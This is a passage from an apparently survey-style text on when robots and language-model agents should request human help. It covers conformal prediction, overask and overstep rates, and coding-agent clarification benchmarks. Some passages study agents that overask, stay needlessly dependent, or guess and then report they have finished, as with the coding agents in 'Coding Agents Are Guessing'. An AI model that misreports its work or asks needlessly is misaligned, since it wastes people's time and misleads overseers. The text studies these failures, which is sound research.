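2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it assigns to each letter is that option's score.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses among them.

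The letters matter because a language model gives long sentences lower probabilities than short ones, whatever they mean. Single letters remove this bias.

Suppose the five scores are 0.62, 0.25, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.2, two options remain and the robot asks. With a threshold of 0.3, only the first remains and the robot acts.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of example scenarios in which somebody has marked the correct option. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios. Suppose the designer accepts a failure rate of 15 per cent. The program looks up the model's score for the correct option in each scenario and ranks the 400 scores from highest to lowest. It multiplies 401 by 0.85, rounds up to 341, and uses the 341st score as the threshold.

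This works because a new scenario of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so the probability that its correct option meets the threshold is at least 341/401, or just over 85 per cent. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. If the model often gives the correct option a low score, the threshold falls, more options meet it, and the robot asks more often.

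The 85 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, and an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too high. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated to a somewhat stricter error rate, so that the promised success rate holds for 99 per cent of calibration sets.

In a task with several steps, the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later, so KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one example and gives it the lowest score that any correct step received. If the correct actions in a three-step task score 0.7, 0.25 and 0.6, the sequence scores 0.25. A threshold of 0.2 then keeps the correct action at every step, and the guarantee applies to the whole task.

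### What the guarantee covers

The robot is guaranteed to complete at least the chosen share of tasks, including those in which a person helps. If the correct option is in the set, either the robot carries it out or the person picks it. If it isn't, the robot may act wrongly, or the person may find no suitable option and stop the robot.

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop. It also assumes that the helper answers correctly, that the text given to the language model describes the relevant objects, and that the robot can carry out the action it chooses. Ren and colleagues name these last three assumptions as limitations.

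The guarantee also weights every failure equally. Bringing the wrong soda and putting a metal bowl in the microwave each count as one failure, although the basic rule would justify far more questions about the bowl. A designer could set separate error rates for the two kinds of task, but would need a calibration set for each.

The guarantee also does not limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. Suppose it acts alone in 30 scenarios out of 100 and asks in the other 70. If every question leads to the right action, the robot could be wrong in 15 of the 30 and still reach its 85 per cent target.

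Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM-2L, a Google language model. In one experiment, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, over 50 trials. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched objects or disposed of them. They compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined scores reach a chosen total. They adjusted that total so that both methods planned correctly at the same rate.

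| Experiment | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Average options kept | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | – | 0 |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | – | 0 |

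KnowNo asked less than Simple Set, but it still asked at least once in 92 per cent of the sorting trials. In the kitchen, 87 per cent of the plans were correct but the robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, which shows how much the assumption about carrying out actions matters.

These results date from 2023 and come from a model that others have since overtaken, so the exact help rates are a poor guide to a robot built today. How the method responds to a weaker model is a more lasting result. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which had a strong bias towards the letters D and E, the help rate rose from 67 to 86 per cent, but the share of correct plans stayed at 87 per cent.

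With several robots, there can be too many options for one multiple-choice question. Three robots with ten possible actions each have 1,000 joint actions. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) describes a method in which the robots choose one after another, each with its own set of options. If a robot's set contains more than one option, the robots first try choosing in a different order. A person decides only after a fixed number of such attempts, and can see at once which robot is unsure.

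### Fewer options or fewer questions

Ren and colleagues aim for minimal help, which they define as the smallest average number of options kept. Conformal prediction achieves this minimum if the model's scores are true probabilities. But a helper who must stop work to answer a question may care much more about how often the robot asks than about how many options it lists.

The two aims can conflict. Suppose 60 per cent of a robot's instructions have two plausible readings, with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The other 40 per cent have six plausible readings, one with a probability of 0.5 and five with 0.1 each. The designer wants the correct reading to be in the set at least 80 per cent of the time.

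| Rule | Correct reading in the set | Average options kept | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every reading above 0.2 | 80% | 1.6 | 60% |
| Ask only about six-reading instructions, and list all six | 82% | 3.0 | 40% |

The threshold rule reaches 80 per cent with the fewest possible options, but it asks 50 per cent more often than the other rule, and it asks where help is less useful. Under the threshold rule, the robot asks about two-reading instructions, which it would guess correctly 70 per cent of the time, and guesses on six-reading instructions, where it would be right only half the time. With R = 100, L = 50 and a perfect helper, asking gains 45 points on a two-reading instruction and 75 on a six-reading one. The rule selects two-reading instructions for questions because adding one option there covers more probability.

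In Ren and colleagues' kitchen data, a version of PaLM-2L with extra training in following instructions reduced the average set size from 2.22 options to 1.86, mostly by shrinking sets of three or four. The help rate stayed at 67 per cent, because the system still asks when a set shrinks from four options to two. Ren and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a planner could instead maximise the number of sets with a single option. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) infer from the result about smallest sets that conformal prediction needs the least human intervention, which doesn't follow.

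In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) limit the help rate. Their robot predicts what a person intends, works out the best action for each likely intention, and asks only if those actions differ. For example, if the person may be sorting by "vegetables" or by "produce", and both mean the same bin, the robot doesn't ask.

The designer sets one limit on how often the correct action may be missing from the set and another on how often the robot may ask. The program then tries many combinations of a confidence threshold and a "temperature", which makes the model's scores more even or more concentrated on the top-scoring option. For each combination, the program counts errors and questions in 400 calibration scenarios and tests whether either true rate could exceed its limit. It keeps only the combinations that pass both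 tests. In a task with a single step, these combinations keep both rates within their limits with 99 per cent confidence.

Sometimes no setting meets both the error limit and the help limit. In the example with two kinds of instruction, a robot that never asks is right 62 per cent of the time. If it may ask about 30 per cent of its instructions, it does best to ask only about those with six readings, where each question raises its chance of being right by 0.5. This brings it to 62 + 15 = 77 per cent. No rule can therefore keep errors to 20 per cent and requests for help to 30 per cent, so the designer has to relax one of the limits or improve the predictor.

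The limit on how often the robot asks for help is weaker over several steps, because a wrong action may take the robot into situations that the calibration set didn't contain, where nothing limits how often it asks. Lidard and colleagues therefore add the error limit to the calibrated help rate to get the limit on the overall help rate. With an error limit of 15 per cent, the designer has to calibrate the help rate to 15 per cent to guarantee an overall rate of at most 30 per cent.

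In a simulation where a robot car had to predict which of five hallways a human driver would take, their method planned correctly in 86 per cent of runs and asked for help in 27 per cent. KnowNo planned correctly in 87 per cent and asked in 58 per cent. With a predictor that was right 68 per cent of the time without help, instead of 59, the method's help rate fell from 27 to 4 per cent. In a household simulation, the method succeeded in 86 per cent of runs without ever asking. That is hard to reconcile with the 61 per cent success of a robot that always acts on its most likely prediction, so the hallway result is better evidence. The gains on real robots were smaller, with help rates falling from 98 to 87 per cent in one sorting task and from 93 to 85 per cent in another.

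### Asking too much and acting wrongly

A help rate of 60 per cent could be ideal or terrible. If 60 per cent of instructions are ambiguous, a robot with this help rate may be asking about exactly those. It may also be asking about the clear ones and guessing at many of the others. Liang and colleagues separate the two mistakes:

- The overask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asks.
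- The overstep rate is the share of wrong actions among the cases in which the robot is certain.

Their method, introspective planning, is meant to reduce both by improving the language model's reasoning before any threshold is applied. For each of 400 example tasks, people supply the correct options and the model explains why they are correct. For a new instruction, the program gives the model the explanations from the three most similar examples, and the model reasons about the new task in the same way. The model can then name the valid options directly, or the program can apply conformal prediction to the model's scores.

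Liang and colleagues compared the methods on 200 household tasks that emphasised safety, using GPT-4 Turbo. Prompt Set shows the model a few examples and then asks it directly for a set of options. The methods that use conformal prediction had a target of 85 per cent.

| Method | Success | Help rate | Overask rate | Overstep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Prompt Set | 82.5% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
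| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, direct answer | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Success here means that the set included what the user wanted. KnowNo came within half a percentage point of its target success rate, but it asked for help on half of the clear tasks, and more than a third of the actions it took alone were wrong. Prompt Set and the conformal version of introspective planning asked for help equally often, so they look equally good by help rate alone, but their overstep rates were 36.2 and 21.6 per cent respectively.

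The direct method did best in the table but offers no guarantee. Part of its lead probably comes from the 85 per cent target, because conformal prediction raises the threshold until about 15 per cent of sets lack the correct option, even if the model could have done better. A stricter target would allow fewer errors but leave more options in the sets, so the system would ask more questions. A designer who needs assurance could measure the direct method on a large test set, but the result would only apply to similar tasks.

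A system can also be right to ask but offer the wrong options. If a user asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple, it counts as having asked for help successfully, even though the apple should not be an option. Introspective planning with direct answers produced exactly the right set of options in 93 per cent of tasks, compared with 37.5 per cent for KnowNo.

What a system asks may matter as much as when it asks. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé trained an agent with poor perception to find objects in simulated houses. It could ask for its location, a better description of its goal, or an easier intermediate goal, and the helper was a program that always answered. About a quarter of the agent's actions were requests, and it succeeded two to seven times as often as agents that never asked. It tended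 to ask for an intermediate goal only after trying for a while, and asked for less information as it got closer to the object.

### Requesting help under a budget

The basic rule compares acting with asking only once. A language-model agent, which uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, may have to choose between them at every step, and asking now can change how much help it needs later.

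Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied when agents should request help in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*. Their agents searched for objects in a simulated house and followed vague instructions, with help from a stronger language model or a search through possible actions, not from a person. They first trained a model to estimate the probability of success from each state, and had the agent request help whenever this probability was too low. This rule identified whole tasks likely to fail, but it worked badly for choosing the individual steps at which to ask.

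An agent that requests help whenever its chance of success falls below a fixed threshold can toggle between asking for help and acting alone. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent. Help raises the chance from 45 to 55 per cent, the agent takes over again, and after one poor step it is back at 45. It can use up its budget this way without leaving the difficult part of the task. The threshold is also based on difficulty (1 − p), when it should be based on how much help improves the chance of success (h − p), as in the basic rule. If the agent has a 5 per cent chance of success alone and a 7 per cent chance with help, the state is very difficult, but help is worth little there.

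Min and colleagues therefore request help only if

extra success > r × extra help used,

where r is a price per intervention and the extra help includes later requests. Suppose r is 0.1. A request that raises the chance of success by 0.2 and leads to no others passes, because 0.2 exceeds 0.1. A request with the same benefit that leads to three more fails, because 0.2 is less than 0.4.

To find the right penalty r for each intervention, the researchers gave the agent help at random while it attempted the training tasks, and recorded how each state led to the next with and without help. A program could then calculate, for any r, the best policy and the average number of interventions it would use. The budget limits only this average, so individual tasks can exceed it. If the average is over budget, the designer raises r and recalculates, which takes minutes and requires no further help. Finally,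 the researchers trained a language model to imitate the policy on new tasks.

The results below are for the harder type of task, with a small LLaMA model as the agent and a better-trained one as the helper.

| When the agent gets help | Tasks completed | Interventions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
| At random, in 10% of states | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| When the estimated difficulty is high | 42.5% | 1.0 |
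| Under the learned policy | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |

With one well-chosen intervention, the agent did almost as well as with nearly eight. The test used only 40 tasks, so the difficulty rule, at 62.5 per cent, did only two tasks worse than random requests, at 67.5 per cent (25 tasks against 27). The learned policy's eight-task lead over the difficulty rule is more convincing.

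This would be harder to do with human helpers. Min and colleagues ran each training task three times at each of seven intervention rates, from never to always, and a receptionist couldn't provide that much help as easily as a stronger model can.

### Learning when help would have helped

When an agent acts without asking for help, it normally doesn't find out whether asking would have improved the result, so its own records are a poor guide to when it should ask. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) addresses this problem with a separate program that decides when an agent should seek support, which can be a person, a tool or further information.

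One approach is to minimise the share of cases in which the agent asks for help, while limiting how often it acts alone when help would have improved the result. If help would improve the result in 200 cases out of 1,000 and the limit is 10 per cent, the agent may act alone in at most 20 of those 200. The best policy is to ask whenever the probability that help would improve the result exceeds a threshold.

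This is close to the basic rule. The quantity h − p is the probability that support corrects a wrong answer minus the probability that it spoils a right one. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 could mean that support corrects 5 per cent of answers and spoils none, or that it corrects 9 per cent and spoils 4. For tasks with a definite answer, Kiyani and colleagues count only the corrections, so their value of support is 5 per cent in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. This makes little difference when the helper is reliable, but with an unreliable helper the policy can favour support that does as much harm as good. Kiyani and colleagues also cite a policy by Dong and colleagues that applies the basic rule to a choice of questions, asking a clarifying question when the expected gain exceeds an explicit penalty for asking.

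The program scores each case by how likely support is to help. It always requests support if the score reaches the threshold, and otherwise requests it with a small probability μ. These random requests show how often the threshold is wrong. With μ = 0.1, the program requests support in about one in ten of the cases below the threshold, so it gives each of those requests ten times the weight.

With a missed-support limit of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the threshold falls by 0.01 × 10 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.08 when a random request below it helped. It rises by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 when a request above it helped, and stays the same when a request didn't help. These movements balance when the agent misses 10 per cent of the cases in which support would help.

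Unlike KnowNo's guarantee, this one doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones, but it holds only up to a margin that shrinks slowly. With μ = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, one term of the margin is still about 59 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which support would have helped, and falls to 5 points only after about 140,000. In the experiments, the error settled near its target much sooner than this formula guarantees.

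Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, with three language models. They compared it with letting each model decide for itself when to seek support. When they set the missed-support limit to the rate the model achieved on its own, one family of learned scores reduced requests in all 12 combinations of task and model, and another did so in 11. A score based only on the model's stated confidence was erratic, and sometimes led to far more requests than the model's own decisions. The models could use support well but judged poorly when they needed it.

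In these tests the support came from stored case details, a database or a stronger model, so nobody was interrupted. With human helpers, the random requests are a drawback, because the program makes them when it predicts that support will be of little use, and a person who receives several pointless questions may stop answering the useful ones. A designer could make μ smaller, but the program would then take longer to correct the threshold.

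### Tests with incomplete instructions

Programming is a good way to test whether agents ask, because requests often leave out something the programmer needs to know. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave underspecified instructions to Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, three tools that let language models write and run code. The tasks involved operating software systems, where a wrong command can damage something in use. Across five combinations of tool and model, they found that missing information mainly led the agents to guess rather than fail. Guessing is harder to notice than failure because the agent may report that it has finished.

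Such a test must check whether questions are necessary as well as count them, because an agent that always asks would get full marks on a count alone. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a training method and reports both measures. The resulting agent asked before answering on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether a question was necessary in 83.95 per cent of all cases, including clear ones. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably on the second measure, much as Prompt Set and introspective planning had the same help rate but different overstep rates.

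Other tests score the questions themselves. *CONTRA* (2026) describes ClarifyCodeBench as having 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with a list of the questions a good programmer would ask. In *CONTRA*'s experiments, an agent may ask at most five questions per task. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that match a listed question not already covered, and recall is the share of listed questions that it asks. If an agent asks five questions and two match the three listed for the task, its precision is 40 per cent and its recall 67 per cent. Questions about complete tasks also lower precision, so the measure penalises overasking. *ClarEval* (2026), which evaluates eleven agents, also penalises both redundant questions and missed requirements.

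Not asking does more harm when the job is larger. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) notes that earlier tests mostly concern single functions or repairs to existing programs, where a misunderstanding has local effects. In a program built from scratch, a missing requirement can affect the whole design. L in the basic rule is therefore larger, so an agent should ask before it starts building, even when it is fairly confident.

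*SWE-Clar* (2026) tests this situation with 100 tasks and nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each agent first questions a simulated client and then builds the software. One score measures how well the agent established the requirements, and the other is the share of tasks in which its software passes every acceptance test. Separate scores distinguish an agent that never asked about a requirement from one that received the right answer but built the wrong thing.

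The client in *SWE-Clar* is another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A simulated client doesn't have to stop other work to answer, and neither precision nor recall includes c, so this kind of test can measure whether a question was relevant but not whether it was worth a person's time.

### How often deployed agents ask

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its models, including Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to the findings that CFA UK reproduced.

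Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a software vendor's summary of the study, lists the most common reasons why Claude Code stopped to ask and why people interrupted it. When Claude Code stopped, it was to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21 per cent, and to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context (32 per cent of interruptions), and in another 17 per cent the agent seemed slow or stuck. Some of the interruptions to supply context are probably missed support, in which a question would have kept the agent from working on a wrong assumption. In others, the agent may have had no reason to think it lacked information.

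The study also found that people supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. CFA UK reports that new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, with the rate rising from 5 to about 9 per cent according to *Measuring agent autonomy*, an anonymous summary on jc-aiwiki. The Decoder reports Anthropic's explanation that new users check each step in advance, so they have less reason to interrupt later.

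A user who approves a command that the agent would have run correctly anyway is exercising oversight (the power to inspect, correct or stop a system), but the agent didn't need her help to complete the task. Fewer approvals therefore don't show that an agent needs less help. Fewer questions don't show it either, unless the work is equally difficult and the results are at least as good. jc-aiwiki reports that among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A better agent would produce this pattern, but so might users who had learned to give clearer instructions.

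These figures don't distinguish necessary questions and interruptions from unnecessary ones. To calculate an overask rate for Claude Code, somebody would have to judge which requests were clear enough to carry out without a question. To calculate an overstep rate, they would have to check the work it did without asking. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so even a low overask rate could mean many interruptions.

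## How can a system learn to need less help?

Min and colleagues and Kiyani and colleagues trained programs that learn when to request help, but the agents that use them don't get better at the task itself. A person can also teach a system to manage without her. Suppose somebody could show the delivery robot, in ten minutes, how to push open the gate for which it now needs the receptionist. Each later delivery by RECEPTION would save the receptionist half a minute. After 20 deliveries, which is one day's work, the time saved would equal the time spent on the demonstration.

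A planner that minimises help one delivery at a time will never ask for a ten-minute demonstration when half a minute of help is enough to complete the current delivery. It should multiply the time saved per delivery by the number of deliveries still to come and by the probability that the robot learns the skill, then compare the result with the ten minutes. If the demonstration works only half the time, it takes 40 later deliveries to break even on average. If it always works and ten robots can share the skill, two deliveries per robot are enough.

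Even a planner that looks ahead may not choose the demonstration if it discounts the future too heavily. With γ = 0.95 per delivery, the later savings are worth 0.5 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 9.5 minutes, so the robot would keep disturbing the receptionist indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 49.5 minutes.

### Learning where a person is unnecessary

Designers sometimes let a system do less alone than it could, until they have seen how it performs. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that learns where it can safely drop these restrictions. The planner also chooses one of four levels of autonomy for every action. The costs in the table come from a driving simulation in a later journal version, *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022).

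| Level | What the person does | Feedback | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None | 10 |
| Verified | Approves or rejects the action in advance | Approval or rejection | 2 |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or none | 1 |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | None | 0 |

The planner combines three models. The domain model is an ordinary MDP in which the system must reach a goal at the lowest cost. The autonomy model lists the levels of autonomy and which of them the system may use for each action in each state. The feedback model estimates how likely each response from the person is, what it costs her to help, and where the system will end up if she takes over.

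The system revises these estimates from feedback and plans accordingly. In the driving simulation, an override adds a penalty of 10, so if the driver overrides a left turn with probability v, a supervised turn has an expected penalty of 1 + 10v, compared with 10 for giving her the wheel. These figures exclude the penalty for the turn itself, which is the same either way. The car's initial estimate of v is 0.5, which gives a supervised turn an expected penalty of 6. If feedback lowers the estimate to 0.05, or one turn in twenty, the expected penalty falls to 1.5.

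An unsupervised turn would require no effort from a person, but at first the car isn't allowed to make one. Under a rule called gated exploration, it must get a person's permission before it tries a new level of autonomy. It considers only levels next to those it already uses, and favours the ones it expects to require little human effort. If the starting restrictions are acceptable to the person, the system will never act at a level they would forbid.

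### What level-optimal means

Basich and colleagues define a system's competence for an action as the optimal level of autonomy for performing it, given how the person actually responds. A system is level-optimal if it acts at its competence in every state. Such a system may still need a lot of help. A robot that asks a person to open every door is level-optimal if she would reject or override all its own attempts. Competence therefore depends on the person as well as the machine, and is limited by what she believes the system can do.

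Basich and colleagues prove that the system becomes level-optimal in the limit, whatever it first assumes about the person's responses, if three conditions hold:

- It keeps encountering every combination of state and action.
- The person's responses are largely consistent and follow fixed probabilities.
- A chain of neighbouring levels, all acceptable to the person, connects a level that the system may use at the start with the best one.

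A system can stop learning altogether if it isn't allowed to use a level of autonomy that it must pass through. For example, a manager might be happy for a robot to cross a quiet car park alone but unwilling to pay anybody to watch it. If the robot starts with verified autonomy, it never reaches unsupervised autonomy, because it would first have to pass through supervised autonomy, which the manager has ruled out.

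The requirement that a person respond with fixed probabilities is also demanding, since people change their minds about a machine as they watch it work. Basich and colleagues reply that the person's responses should eventually settle if the machine's abilities stay the same. They suggest a training period for the person, or standard criteria for approving and overriding actions.

### Deliveries and driving in simulation

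The 2020 experiments tested how long this learning takes. In one, a simulated robot delivered packages on a campus with busy pedestrian crossings and coloured doors. The colours showed which doors it could open, but their meaning varied by building. At crossings and doors, the robot could at first use only the two lowest levels. The table shows the share of its actions at each level as it repeated a single delivery.

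| Who is involved | At the start | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person performs | 12.5% | 25% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Person approves | 45.8% | 12.5% | None | None |
| Person supervises | None | 50% | None | None |
| No person | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

Learning increased the robot's need for human help before reducing it. A person took part in 58 per cent of actions at the start, 88 per cent at delivery 25 and 12.5 per cent at delivery 150. Someone who evaluated the method at delivery 25 would have concluded that it made the robot need more help.

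By delivery 150, after about 275 feedback signals, the robot was level-optimal in almost all the states that its route could reach. When the start and destination changed each time, it needed about 450 deliveries and 375 signals to become almost completely level-optimal across the campus, but it could then do a new delivery well on the first attempt.

In the other experiment, a car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. The car became level-optimal in almost 90 per cent of all states with fewer than 60 signals, and its final plan needed no human help. In a summary of his doctoral work, *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy*, Basich (2020) reports that reaching level-optimality in all reachable states took about 30 episodes and 50 signals, with the expected cost falling from about 25 to 10. Those figures probably refer to the car, since the delivery robot needed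 several times as many signals.

The journal version tested helpers who make mistakes by simulating a car that drove between places on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts, with drivers whose consistency was 0.8, 0.9 or 1. The car became level-optimal in all reachable states with each driver, but the least consistent driver had to give roughly twice as many signals. A driver who started at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 after each trip did about as well as the more consistent ones, so early mistakes did little lasting harm.

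The car also learned to change its routes, and by the hundredth trip it tended to avoid the town centre and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads would have required more help. A comparison car that always drove under supervision, and planned without considering the driver's responses, kept needing the driver's help at a steady rate.

### When consistent feedback looks random

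All this assumes that the system's model includes the factors behind the person's decisions. Suppose a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and its model doesn't distinguish between them. Even a perfectly consistent person will approve some attempts and reject others, with no pattern that the robot can detect. The robot may then learn to always ask.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, use this apparent randomness as a clue. Their program looks for a state the robot has visited often but in which it still can't predict the person's response. It then tests whether a feature the robot can sense but doesn't yet use, such as the door's size, would improve the prediction. If so, it adds that feature to the model.

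In another campus simulation, the person considered visibility at crossings and the size and opening mechanism of doors, none of which the robot's model included at first. The researchers also added false clues, such as door colours that correlated closely with door sizes. With varied deliveries, the extended system became almost completely level-optimal, while the original improved by only a few percentage points and kept needing feedback. With one repeated delivery, the extended system never learned what mattered at crossings, because it used only one crossing. A robot that keeps to the route needing the least help may therefore not encounter enough different situations to improve.

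The missing information can also keep a system dependent on help. In some of the 2022 driving simulations, the car without this extension learned to hand control to the driver in many situations that it could sometimes have managed. Once she was doing all the driving in those situations, she no longer approved or overrode the car's actions, so it received no evidence that it was asking for help too often.

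Real drivers are harder to predict than simulated ones. Basich and colleagues analysed overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype car. The strongest correlation between any feature in the car's model and any type of override was about 0.55 for one driver and at most 0.4 for the other. The patterns also differed between the drivers, so a car could not simply apply what it had learned from one driver to the other.

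### Several operators and changing conditions

*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extended the model to several operators. The state now includes each operator's condition, such as busy or available, and circumstances such as the weather and the demand from other vehicles. Unlike Costen and colleagues' drone planner, the model treats all of these as directly observable.

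In a small example from the paper, the best route to a valuable destination crosses ice, which an expert can manage but an apprentice can't, and each is on duty half the time. The original model represents the operator as someone who succeeds on ice about half the time, so it always chooses the less valuable destination. The extended model uses the ice route when the expert is on duty. Two plans then earn the same reward, and the model chooses the one that gives her less to do.

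Mahmud and colleagues tested the extension on a drone that takes photographs. An operator could take difficult pictures for it and check their quality, but she was sometimes busy with other drones.

| Planner | Task reward | Human cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses an operator, ignores human cost | 286 | 178 | 107 |
| Original competence-aware system | 260 | 144 | 116 |
| Extended system | 213 | 24 | 188 |

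The extended system cut the human cost by 83 per cent, but its task reward was 18 per cent lower than the original's. It maximises a weighted sum, and with these weights the reduction in human cost outweighed the lost reward. A planner that gave the task strict priority would have rejected this trade-off. These results come from planners that already knew how the operator would respond, so they measure the benefit of a better model, not the speed of learning. In a separate learning test, the extended system became level-optimal everywhere, while the original stopped at 78 per cent.

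In a simulation of delivery vehicles, the extended system had the lowest average cost on all eight routes. It also made about half as many requests as the original.

### Paying for demonstrations

A competence-aware system learns where it can act alone, but it doesn't get better at driving or opening doors. Rigter and colleagues describe a robot that does improve. It either runs one of its own controllers or asks a human to steer, and one of those controllers learns from the human's demonstrations and by trial and error.

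A demonstration carries a penalty of 1 and a failure carries a penalty of 5, because someone has to rescue the robot. Both penalties represent human time. If the robot's probability of success is p, acting alone carries an average penalty of 5(1 − p), so the robot should ask for a demonstration when p is below 0.8. The robot can only estimate p roughly, from earlier attempts, giving more weight to situations similar to the current one. It uses only the last 50 episodes because its skill is changing.

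To learn more about its own ability, the robot is deliberately optimistic. It calculates the cost of acting alone as

5 × (1 − p − ασ),

where σ is the uncertainty in its estimate and α sets the degree of optimism. With p = 0.7, σ = 0.15 and α = 1, the result is 0.75, so it tries by itself. If more experience leaves p at 0.7 but reduces σ to 0.05, the result is 1.25 and it asks.

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: a simulated arm pushing blocks across a table, a simulated robot driving through a gap, and a real robot driving through a partly closed door. They compared it with a fixed schedule in which a person gives all the demonstrations first and the robot then works alone. For the simulations, the table shows the best result of each approach without a ready-made controller. For the real robot, it shows the single run of each. The last column gives the total cost if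 a person controlled every attempt, with each attempt counted as 1.

| Task | Attempts | Learns when to ask | Demonstrations first | Person every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing | 1,200 | 758 | 934 | 1,200 |
| Simulated driving | 400 | 358 | 349 | 400 |
| Real driving | 400 | 442 | 517 | 400 |

In block pushing, the method's total cost was 19 per cent lower than that of the best fixed schedule. Adding a ready-made controller that succeeded about 70 per cent of the time reduced the cost slightly further, to 746, because the robot tended to use it where it was likely to work. On the real robot, the method and a fixed schedule both used 142 demonstrations, but the method's cost was 15 per cent lower because it had 60 failures instead of 75.

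But the real robot hadn't yet saved any human time. It used 442 units, while a person who never failed could have done all 400 attempts in 400. If the robot then worked alone and failed one time in ten, each attempt would take an average of 0.5 units instead of 1, and it would make up the extra 42 units after 84 more attempts.

The simulated driving result shows a gap in the rule, which gives every request for help a cost of 1 however much the robot would learn from the demonstration. The bonus for uncertainty encourages the robot to try its own controller, not to ask for teaching. On this task, which the robot could learn from demonstrations alone, cautious settings that asked more often did better, and a fixed schedule of 130 demonstrations at the start did slightly better still, with a cost of 349 against 358. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, and nobody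 would know in advance to choose 130. With only 70 demonstrations, the fixed schedule had a cost of 517.

The penalty for failure also determines how much help the robot requests. In block pushing, raising the penalty from 3 to 7 increased the average number of demonstrations from 281 to 421. Someone who overestimates the trouble of rescuing a robot, and so sets the penalty too high, will therefore spend more time teaching it than necessary.

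### A limited supply of teaching

In a block-pushing task with a limit of 120 demonstrations, a robot that received them all at the start did better early on. But a robot that chose when to use them reached a high success rate sooner, probably because it asked in situations it hadn't yet mastered.

ThriftyDAgger, a method from 2021, applies this idea within a task. The designer sets a target for how often the robot may ask for help, and the robot adjusts its thresholds to match. It asks in unfamiliar states, where it has no example to imitate, and in risky ones, where it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. It needs both tests because an unfamiliar state may be harmless and a familiar one may be difficult.

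Fleet-DAgger followed in 2022 and deals with many robots that learn from a few people. It ranks the robots by how much they need attention and assigns people to those at the top. Its measure of success, return on human effort, is roughly the fleet's total reward divided by the human effort it used. This ratio rewards teaching that reduces the need for help later, as long as the measurement period is long enough to include that reduction. It can also favour a fleet that achieves less. A fleet that scores 95 points with 10 minutes of help has a return of 9.5 per minute, and one that scores 50 points with 2 minutes has a return of 25. A planner that put the task first would choose the fleet that scores 95.

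### Mistakes in the lessons

A supervised system learns from the absence of an override, which may mean only that the supervisor wasn't looking. Suppose one turn in ten is bad enough to need an override. A driver who notices every bad turn has a 12 per cent chance of going 20 turns without overriding the car, and a driver who notices half of them has a 36 per cent chance. The less attentive driver's car is so about three times as likely to get a clean record it doesn't deserve. Gated exploration offers limited protection, because the person who gives permission may be the one who missed the mistakes. She may also lose practice as the car needs her less.

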